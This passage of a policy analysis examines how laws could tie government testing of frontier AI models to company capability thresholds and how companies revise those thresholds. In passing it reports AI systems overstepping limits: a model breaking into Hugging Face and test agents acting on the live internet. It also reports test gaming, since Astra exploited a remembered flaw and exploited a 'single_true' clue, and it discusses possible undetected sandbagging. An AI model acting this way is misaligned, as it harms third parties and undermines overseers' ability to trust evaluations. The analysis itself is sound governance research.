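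The law would also need to define clearly when internal use begins. OpenAI separates research, in which it trains and tests models in sandboxes, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A legal duty could apply at the same point, but the Hugging Face breach happened before that point, during testing. Preventing a similar breach would require containment rules for training and testing.

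The meaning of "release" is also uncertain. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the general public, but outside organisations used it. If the law covered only general release, a company could give a powerful model to dozens of partners without a government test. If it covered every outside user, the company might need a government test before sharing an early version with a few pilot users or private safety testers.

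Government testers can also cause harm of this kind. In one cyber evaluation that AISI ran 122 times, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs, targeting real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. More mandatory testing would create more opportunities for such accidents, so a testing body would need containment as good as it expects from companies.

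### Leaving the other dangers to other rules

A defender of company thresholds could reply that they are mainly meant for misuse by outsiders, such as criminals or terrorists, and shouldn't be expected to cover all these cases. Outsiders usually cannot use a model until the company releases it, so testing before release makes sense for this danger. Other rules could cover accidents in training, disobedient agents and newly discovered jailbreaks.

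This is a good reply to the Hugging Face case. Secure sandboxes can be required without stretching the meaning of a cyber threshold, and a company should contain its agents whether or not they have reached the High or Critical threshold. It is also a fair reply to the June order, because safeguards can fail long after a model has passed its tests.

But the reply does not account for the case of Mythos Preview. Anthropic feared that outsiders would use the model to attack computer systems. The thresholds are supposed to cover this kind of misuse, but Anthropic had no threshold for it. To fix this, a law would have to name the dangers for which every company needs a threshold, as the EU's Code of Practice already does.

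Company thresholds also cover harmful actions by the model itself, not only misuse. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers a model that autonomously exploits or tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions. OpenAI wants its safeguards for Critical cyber models to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. This is sensible, since the same hacking ability is useful to a criminal and to an agent that ignores its instructions.

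The other rules also have to exist. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no law makes either one automatically trigger government testing. California's duty to report loss of control also doesn't apply to a break-in that hurts nobody.

In June the government used a much broader power to cut off all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic then cut off everyone else. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute.

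A testing law could provide part of that process by adding two triggers that do not depend on capability thresholds: a serious incident during training, testing or internal use, and credible evidence that outsiders can get around a released model's safeguards. The incident trigger would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have required an outside test before OpenAI resumed work with the same models. The safeguard trigger would have let the government examine the reported jailbreak of Anthropic's model before deciding whether to cut off its users.

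## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

The argument's third premise is that a developer will recognise when a model has crossed a threshold and declare it in time. Frameworks define most thresholds in words, such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and nobody can measure that directly. A company has to choose tests that stand in for it, decide which scores would be worrying, and judge whether the results mean the model has crossed the threshold.

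### From a sentence to a finding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry group, describes how developers usually do this. Together with the final approval inside the company, the process has five steps:

1. The company describes how somebody could use a model to cause severe harm, and what currently stops them.
2. It chooses tests of the abilities that would remove those obstacles.
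3. It sets a cut-off score for each test.
4. Experts interpret the scores along with other evidence.
5. Senior staff accept or reject the experts' conclusion.

The company has some discretion at every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives enough detail about biology to follow each step.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices who want to make known weapons. The company assumes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. It therefore tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. The assumption is reasonable, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that experts may identify the wrong obstacle. A model could then fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way.

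OpenAI used four tests. In the virology test, the model reads about a laboratory problem and must pick out every true statement from a list. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI set the cut-off at 31 percent, roughly the score that one expert in five would beat. It used the same one-in-five standard for two other tests. One of these, TroubleshootingBench, had been taken by only twelve experts, so the cut-off depended on the scores of two or three people. For the tacit knowledge test, which covers all the stages of making a biological weapon, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer. The group scored 80 percent, which is presumably harder to beat than a typical expert's score.

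| Test | Cut-off | Astra, original score | Astra, refusals counted as correct | GPT-6 Sol, reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology troubleshooting** | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% |
| **ProtocolQA (published lab methods)** | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% |
| **Tacit knowledge** | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| **TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab methods)** | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% |

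Astra passed three of the four cut-offs when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI also treated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released on 22 September, as High, although that model's reported scores passed only two. The company calls its cut-offs "indicative", and no fixed number of passes decides the result. It also thinks two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be useful.

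The cut-offs for the Critical biology threshold are even more debatable. OpenAI used four tests of skills that could help someone design a new pathogen, such as predicting which coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. It set the cut-offs for three of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that doing so was difficult. Astra failed all four tests. It came closest on predicting how well altered virus shells would package their contents, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. With a cut-off of 0.5, both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed that test.

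A test can also measure something different from what the threshold describes. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one test, Astra had to solve 41 real problems from the company's research experiments that had taken staff hours or days. It solved 32, which was below the cut-off. The threshold concerns the effect on a whole research staff, so someone could accept this result and still doubt OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was below High.

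At the last step, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

### How scoring can change the result

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, and Astra's original score corresponds to 38 correct answers. On another 16, Astra refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer because OpenAI had trained it not to help with dangerous biology. Astra scores 63 percent if these 16 responses count as failures, 90 percent if they count as successes, and about 86 percent (38 out of 44) if they are left out. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, left refusals out when it scored its own tests.

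Astra falls below the 80 percent cut-off only under the first method. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, which makes sense because users might get around the refusals. For the Critical biology tests, it also used a version of the model without this safety training, which avoids much of the problem. But a law that set the threshold only as "scores above 80 percent" would let the company choose among three results.

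METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied far more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's attempts. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a framework had set a threshold at a 40-hour working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it under two of the three scoring methods.

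A high score can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's highest success rate on this version was 31.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for GPT-6 Sol.

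OpenAI also retired a biology test partly because the test's software contained a clue. Models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred that only one would from a setting in the test environment that had "single_true" in its name.

Other problems make scores too low. Users often find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools in the months after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for these improvements. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming.

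### The rule-out standard

The evidence is often unclear, so what a company must do when in doubt matters a great deal. Under the rule-out standard, a company in doubt must treat the model as having crossed the threshold, while under a positive-proof standard it does so only once there is evidence that the model has. The two standards lead to the same result for a very weak model or an obviously dangerous one, but to different results for models in between.

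In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated it as High anyway and turned on the safeguards for that level. According to Fortune (2025), these included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5 and described it in nearly the same words. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends that other developers take this kind of precaution.

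A testing law tied to OpenAI's High biology threshold would have applied to ChatGPT agent under a rule-out standard, but not under a positive-proof standard, which would also have excluded GPT-5. The positive-proof standard might even have excluded Astra, more than a year later, because OpenAI still described Astra's High biology rating as precautionary and thought that laboratory studies with people might change it.

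OpenAI took the same precaution in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had rated that way. A rule requiring proof that a model had crossed the threshold would again not have triggered a test at the time.

Whether doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is *p*. Testing a model that turns out to be below the threshold costs *C*, mostly in delay and testers' time. Failing to test one that is above it causes an expected loss of *L*. Testing is then worthwhile if:

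*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a missed test is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the government should test whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. If a test would prevent only half of the loss, the cutoff rises to 1/26, or about 4 percent. Waiting until a company is 95 percent sure would be justified only if an unnecessary test were 19 times as bad as a missed one. That is hard to believe when the threshold is for catastrophic harm, so the rule-out standard seems much better suited to deciding which models to test.

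A law could treat a threshold as crossed whenever a company can't rule out the capability. This rule is less suitable for deciding which models to ban than for deciding which to test, because a ban is far more serious than a month's delay. It could also send nearly every new frontier model to the government, since nobody can completely rule out a capability. The law would have to say what counts as ruling one out.

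The Frontier Model Forum describes two common ways to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One is to compare the model's performance with that of human experts. If novices using the model still do much worse than experts on the important steps, the company concludes that the obstacle remains. The other is to compare the model with an earlier one that the company has already judged safe enough. OpenAI used the second method to decide that GPT-6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for hacking. On automated tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. This method saves a lot of work, but if OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol, it is probably wrong about GPT-6 Sol too.

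### When the clock would have started for Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It still called the evidence preliminary on 18 August, so it apparently reached a firm conclusion between then and its 1 September announcement, two days before the release.

A law with a thirty-day government test could start the thirty days at any of these points:

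| Event that starts the test | Start | End | Days after the actual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical** | 6 August | 5 September | 2 |
| **OpenAI announces this** | 7 August | 6 September | 3 |
| **OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical** | 18 August to 1 September | 17 September to 1 October | 14 to 28 |
| **OpenAI announces this** | 1 September | 1 October | 28 |

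If doubt about whether Astra had crossed the threshold had been enough to trigger testing, the government could have tested the model while OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards. Requiring a firm conclusion would have delayed the test until OpenAI was nearly ready to release Astra. A cautious standard can therefore delay a company less than a permissive one, provided the model really has crossed the threshold.

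The drawback of starting early is that testers would receive an unfinished model. Some developers test a version from partway through training and then use automated measures to check that later changes stay within acceptable limits, but the Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far. The government would probably need to run a second, shorter round of tests on the final version.

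### Was Astra really Critical?

OpenAI had much stronger evidence by September. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened by their makers with extra defences against attack. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

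The security company Irregular also tested Astra. In one set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular worked without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

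A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

A company that wanted to avoid a government test could have used the same evidence to argue that Astra was below Critical. It could have pointed out that two targets are not "many", that people had to tell Astra to attack the public version of the browser, and that an outside tester saw no success against fully hardened systems.

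OpenAI's conclusion still seems right, since the framework requires only one of the two conditions and Astra compromised both targets when given little more than a stated goal. But a regulator that had to prove this against the company's wishes could have faced a long dispute. Under a rule-out standard, the company would have had to show that Astra was below Critical, and the attack on the browser would have made that very difficult.

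### What the government's review adds

Sam Altman called the voluntary government review of Astra "productive", according to CBS News. The scheme asks companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release. A full 30-day review ending on 3 September would have had to start on 4 August, two days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical.

Neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Outsiders cannot use the review to check OpenAI's determination, however thorough it may have been. Because the framework is confidential, they also cannot find out what standard the government applied.

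The system card also describes outside checks by SecureBio, which tested Astra's knowledge of biology, and the UK AI Security Institute, which examined whether the model had abilities that would help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI made the final decision in every category.

### Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5.5

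In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1, its lower chemical and biological threshold, but not CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

A trigger at CB-1 would therefore have applied to Opus 5.5 under either standard. In April, Anthropic had been unsure whether Claude Mythos Preview reached this threshold, so the choice of standard would have mattered for that model.

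The CB-2 finding is harder to check because Anthropic does not specify in its framework which test results would settle the question. Government testers with access to the model could at least run their own tests and consult their own weapons experts.

They could not do the same for research speed, because the evidence is in Anthropic's records of its own work. The company's conclusion also changed quickly. About seven weeks after releasing Opus 5.5, it declared in a November filing that the automated-research threshold had been met, based partly on a forecast. The result might have been different under a law that required an observed doubling than under one that accepted a forecast.

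### The case for judgement

Companies reply that judgement is unavoidable. The Frontier Model Forum writes that even with the most realistic simulations of an attack, estimating the real risk requires "significant judgment in the face of deep uncertainty". A simulation may understate the danger because it includes too few people, or overstate it because the organisers provide a laboratory and clear instructions that a real attacker might lack.

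Experts can notice problems with test results and adjust for them, which is a good reason not to let scores alone decide. A rule that a model is High only if it passes all four biology cut-offs would have rated Astra below High, despite its strong virology results. A rule based on ExploitBench alone would have relied on a score that Astra may have reached partly from memory.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, but someone other than the company could exercise it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. The paper found that thresholds often used subjective words such as "severe", and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the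 twelve companies got no points for involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and several frameworks have changed since. Still, most of these documents would give a court little basis for judging whether a company had decided properly.

A company can also misjudge a model in good faith. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule-out standard would not necessarily have helped, since it works only if the company has doubts. Penalties for late declarations would not have helped much either, because a company cannot declare a danger it has not noticed. To catch such mistakes, someone outside the company has to test models that the company believes are below the threshold.

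## Changing the threshold or what follows from it

The argument's fourth premise is that a threshold and the consequence of crossing it stay fixed long enough to bind the company. None of the three leading companies has promised this. OpenAI called its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "a living document" in the introduction. Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy, and Google expects its framework to "evolve substantially". Anthropic has issued nine versions, Google has issued four since May 2024, and OpenAI has issued two since December 2023 and announced a rewrite.

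A company can loosen a trigger by raising or narrowing the threshold, dropping a category of risk, weakening the consequence, or making the consequence depend on what competitors do. All four have happened:

| Change | Example | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrowing the threshold** | Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons, 26 May 2026 | Models that can "significantly help threat actors" | Models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
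| **Dropping a category** | OpenAI, persuasion, 15 April 2025 | Critical: content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" | No threshold |
| **Weakening the consequence** | Anthropic, protection of model weights, 14 May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Security need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider |
| **Depending on competitors** | Anthropic, pausing, 24 February 2026 | Safeguards required whatever other developers do | Delay required "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

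A single revision can also loosen a threshold in one respect and tighten it in another. When Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new weapons, it also lowered the required potential damage from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. The new threshold therefore covers a model that can replace a missing specialist in designing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, which the old one did not. It no longer covers a model that gives a team significant help with a far more destructive weapon but cannot replace the specialist.

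### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the later levels largely undefined. It wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

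Anthropic kept the commitment in version 2.0, in October 2024, but changed some of the conditions around it. Previously, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help automatically required stricter safeguards. Under the new version, this ability only prompted further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level first described, did not justify ASL-3. Anthropic also added a threshold for automated AI research.

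Anthropic also gave itself six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. It disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, and argued that rushing made the tests worse.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its stated reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May, so the promise would soon have required it to define tests for ASL-4. In the May 2025 edition, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

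On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and kept a duty to delay only in the two competitive situations described earlier.

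Anthropic replaced the old commitment with regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

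- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act.
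- **One company might be unable to meet the later requirements.** RAND considered its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics reply that its staff described the policy as much firmer. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees described the policy as binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider the commitment broken,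 and that some no longer trust safety commitments from any AI company.

The critics have the better case on the third reason. A promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate matters most when adequate ones are hard or impossible to build. Anthropic is repeating its argument that a unilateral pause would achieve too little. That may be true, but it is a reason to change the consequence of crossing the threshold, and has no bearing on whether the threshold marked a real danger. It is also a reason for a law that binds every developer.

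Anthropic may still be more cautious than its written policy requires. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it is postponing its next training run and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. But a law based on Anthropic's framework could enforce only what the company had written in it.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a threshold for persuasion. In April 2025 the company decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet all five criteria and said it would deal with persuasion elsewhere in its safety work.

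thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to deal with many effects of persuasive AI, but does not think this excuses OpenAI. If a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs, it would be too late for schools or newspapers to prepare people. Dropping the category also made later models harder to judge, because OpenAI's framework no longer required tests that would show whether they crossed the old threshold.

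OpenAI had chosen to stop tracking manipulation as a separate category. The EU's Code of Practice later restored some attention to this danger by requiring tiers for it.

OpenAI tightened other parts of the framework in April 2025, promising stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

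OpenAI announced the next rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical. According to Constantin, the company said that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The timing looks suspicious because a company that rewrites its framework as a model nears the top threshold could raise that threshold.

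There is no sign that OpenAI did so. Two weeks after the announcement, it designated Astra Critical under the existing definition. It also required continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. GPT-6.2 Astra's ratings in November still used the same categories and levels.

### Google's changes

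Google did not change its thresholds for severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or automated research between versions 3.0 and 3.1. Several other changes were stricter:

- It added a Tracked Capability Level for weapons, below the existing threshold.
- It raised the recommended security for models at its misuse thresholds from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.
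- It turned an "illustrative" threshold for models that might evade human control into a tracked level with regular risk assessments.

Other changes loosened Google's commitments. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised another risk assessment whenever a later version of a model had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. It has since narrowed this test and added an exemption for low-risk releases. It also now promises to review the framework every year rather than update it.

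Google also removed a higher, illustrative level for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their output. Google had attached no firm duties to that level, so removing it had little immediate effect, but a future law could no longer use it as a trigger.

Google's list of changes includes the new levels and the stronger security. It describes the rest mostly as more detail about risk management and omits that some of this detail reduces the number of assessments. A regulator would have to compare the full texts to find that out. On balance, Google tightened its rules for models that reach a threshold but gave itself more freedom to decide when to check whether a model has reached one.

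### When a company's duties depend on its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

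Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 50 percent. If OpenAI reduced its figure to 80 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival. The promise not to increase overall risk might rule out such a large reduction, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it did.

Google has a similar rule in both versions. When it decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then probably add less risk. Google can also accept weaker security for the same reason.

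This reasoning can be sound for each release but still produce a bad result overall. One careless release could give two other companies a reason to relax their safeguards, and a fourth company could then compare its own safeguards with those weaker ones.

Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards under its policy. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay. But a careful company that falls behind can lose its duty to delay even if its policy stays the same, because that duty depends partly on whether it still has a lead.

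### Correcting a threshold or escaping it

A company sometimes has good reason to change a threshold. A threshold can be too low, measure the wrong ability or miss a new danger. Nobody outside the company can observe its motives, but four signs help to distinguish a correction from an escape:

- **Timing.** A change is more suspicious after a model has come close to the threshold.
- **Direction.** A change is more suspicious if it frees the company from a duty that would soon apply.
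- **Reason.** New evidence about the danger is a better reason than the cost of safeguards or pressure from competitors.
- **Comparison.** The company should judge its current models under both wordings and publish the two results.

Timing alone would cast doubt on too many revisions, because companies often discover that a threshold is unclear only when a model approaches it. Timing is most useful together with the other signs.

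| Revision | Timing | Direction | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, six months between tests, October 2024** | After a round finished three days late | Looser | Partly an escape, though better tests are a real benefit |
| **OpenAI, persuasion, April 2025** | The stated reason did not depend on a particular model | Looser | A narrower scope, with no clear evidence of escape |
| **Anthropic, insiders, May 2025** | The month it activated ASL-3 | Looser | Suspicious timing, but a reason based on the danger |
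| **Anthropic, pausing, February 2026** | Two weeks after it said a threshold was getting harder to rule out | Looser | Largely an escape from a costly duty, openly explained |
| **Google, version 3.1, April 2026** | Google named no model as the reason | Mostly stricter | Mostly a correction |
| **Anthropic, new weapons, May 2026** | Shortly before the June order on its newest models | Mixed | Unclear without results under both wordings |
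| **Anthropic, research speed, July 2026** | As research was speeding up | Mostly narrower | Probably a correction |
| **OpenAI, planned rewrite, August 2026** | Eleven days after the Astra warning | Stricter in practice | No evidence of escape so far |

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. It argued that a biological threat would involve many people using an unguarded model, and that such people would be more likely to find a jailbreak than to steal the model's weights. It added that few employees could carry out the theft anyway. This argument is about danger, which counts in Anthropic's favour, but the change still reduced the security that ASL-3 required just as Anthropic had to provide it.

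In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The July 2026 change excluded a doubling that merely offsets a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI tools doubled it again, the pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met.

This change narrowed one way of meeting the threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so if the change was meant to avoid that, it failed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also gives both changed thresholds their own sections, which makes the changes easier for outsiders to notice.

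### Which version would a law use?

A testing law could refer to a company's framework "as amended", so that each new version takes effect automatically. Or it could refer to the version in force on a fixed date, which the company cannot change. The two approaches treat the four kinds of revision differently:

| Change | Framework "as amended" | Version on a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| **Raising or narrowing the threshold** | Models between the old and new thresholds no longer need a test | They still need one |
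| **Dropping a category** | That danger no longer triggers a test | The trigger remains, but the company may stop checking for the danger |
| **Weakening the consequence** | No effect on government testing if the law itself requires it; a duty to follow the framework becomes weaker | The company must keep the old safeguards if the law enforces them |
| **Depending on competitors** | A rival's conduct can change the company's duties | The same, if the fixed version already contains the clause |

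If the law refers to a company's framework as amended, the company could change the law's effect very quickly by amending the framework. Anthropic needs its board's approval for an amendment, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. California's 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a change would not slow the company down.

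Suppose OpenAI had been subject to such a law in August 2026 and wanted to avoid the government test. After its first warning about Astra, it could have redefined Critical to require successful attacks on ten well-protected systems. Its experts' tests had shown success on two, so it could have argued that Astra no longer needed a government test. OpenAI did not do this, but the law would have relied on OpenAI choosing not to.

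Frequent revisions would cause trouble even if every company acted honestly, because a new version could take effect during a test and the testers would need to know which one applied. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. If a thirty-day government test had started on a random day in that period, a new version would have had about an 85 percent chance of taking effect before the test ended.

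Tying the law to the frameworks as they stood on a fixed date solves that problem but preserves old mistakes. A law that used the December 2023 versions would have kept OpenAI's persuasion category. It would also have kept Anthropic's threshold for self-copying models, which the company later considered too low for ASL-3 safeguards. It would have missed the threshold for automated research that Anthropic added in 2024, and Google had not yet published a framework. A law that used the versions of 1 January 2026 would have kept Anthropic's broader pause commitment but missed Google's new level for weapons risks.

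A law that fixes the version of a company's framework is also only as good as the document it chooses. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, that the company wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal use. It also reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic has taken other costly steps for safety, such as delaying Mythos. A law that fixed the date of the weaker document would still leave out the stricter one.

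The safer default is to tie mandatory testing to a fixed version of the company's thresholds, provided that the company must keep testing for every danger in that version. The law could then require official approval only for changes that loosen a threshold, and let stricter ones take effect immediately. If a change is stricter in some ways and looser in others, as with Anthropic's new-weapons threshold, a model that crossed either the old or the new version would need a test while approval was pending. The law would also have to say that a competitor's conduct never cancels the test, because competitors can change what they do even when the text stays the same.

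## How a testing duty changes what companies declare

The argument's fifth premise is that a legal duty would not change how companies write their thresholds, test their models or report the results. Companies' past declarations are weak evidence for this because none of them required a company to wait for a government test.

### The cost of declaring

Suppose a company knows that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it declares this, it must wait *D* days for the government's test, and each day costs it *V*. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability *q* that somebody finds out. It then pays a penalty *P* and suffers a loss of reputation worth *R*. A company that cares only about money will declare the crossing if:

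*D* × *V* ≤ *q* × (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the test takes 30 days and each day's delay costs the company $5 million, so declaring costs $150 million. If a company that doesn't declare has a 50% chance of being discovered, and discovery wouldn't hurt its reputation, the penalty must be at least $300 million for the expected cost of not declaring to match the cost of declaring.

The real value of *V* is hard to estimate from outside the company. Customers can keep using the company's older model during the delay, and some will buy the new one later, so the company loses less than a month's revenue. But it may lose much more if a competitor launches first.

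The penalties in current US law are far below $300 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which contains SB 53's penalties, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. With an even chance of discovery, the expected penalty for one violation is $500,000, which equals the cost of about two and a half hours' delay. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which at the same odds would have offset only one day's delay. California did not design these penalties to enforce a testing duty, and a legislature that added such a duty would need larger ones. A maximum of 3 percent of annual turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, reaches $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

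The required penalty depends heavily on the chance of discovery and the length of the delay. A test that started when OpenAI first publicly expressed doubt about Astra would have delayed the release by only three days, costing $15 million at $5 million a day.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed for a 30-day delay | Penalty needed for a 3-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| **90 percent** | $167 million | $17 million |
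| **50 percent** | $300 million | $30 million |
| **10 percent** | $1.5 billion | $150 million |

Discovery also requires proof. If the government examines half of all undeclared models, and its tests prove only half of the crossings in those it examines, the chance of discovery is 25 percent. The penalty for hiding a crossing to avoid a 30-day delay must then be $600 million.

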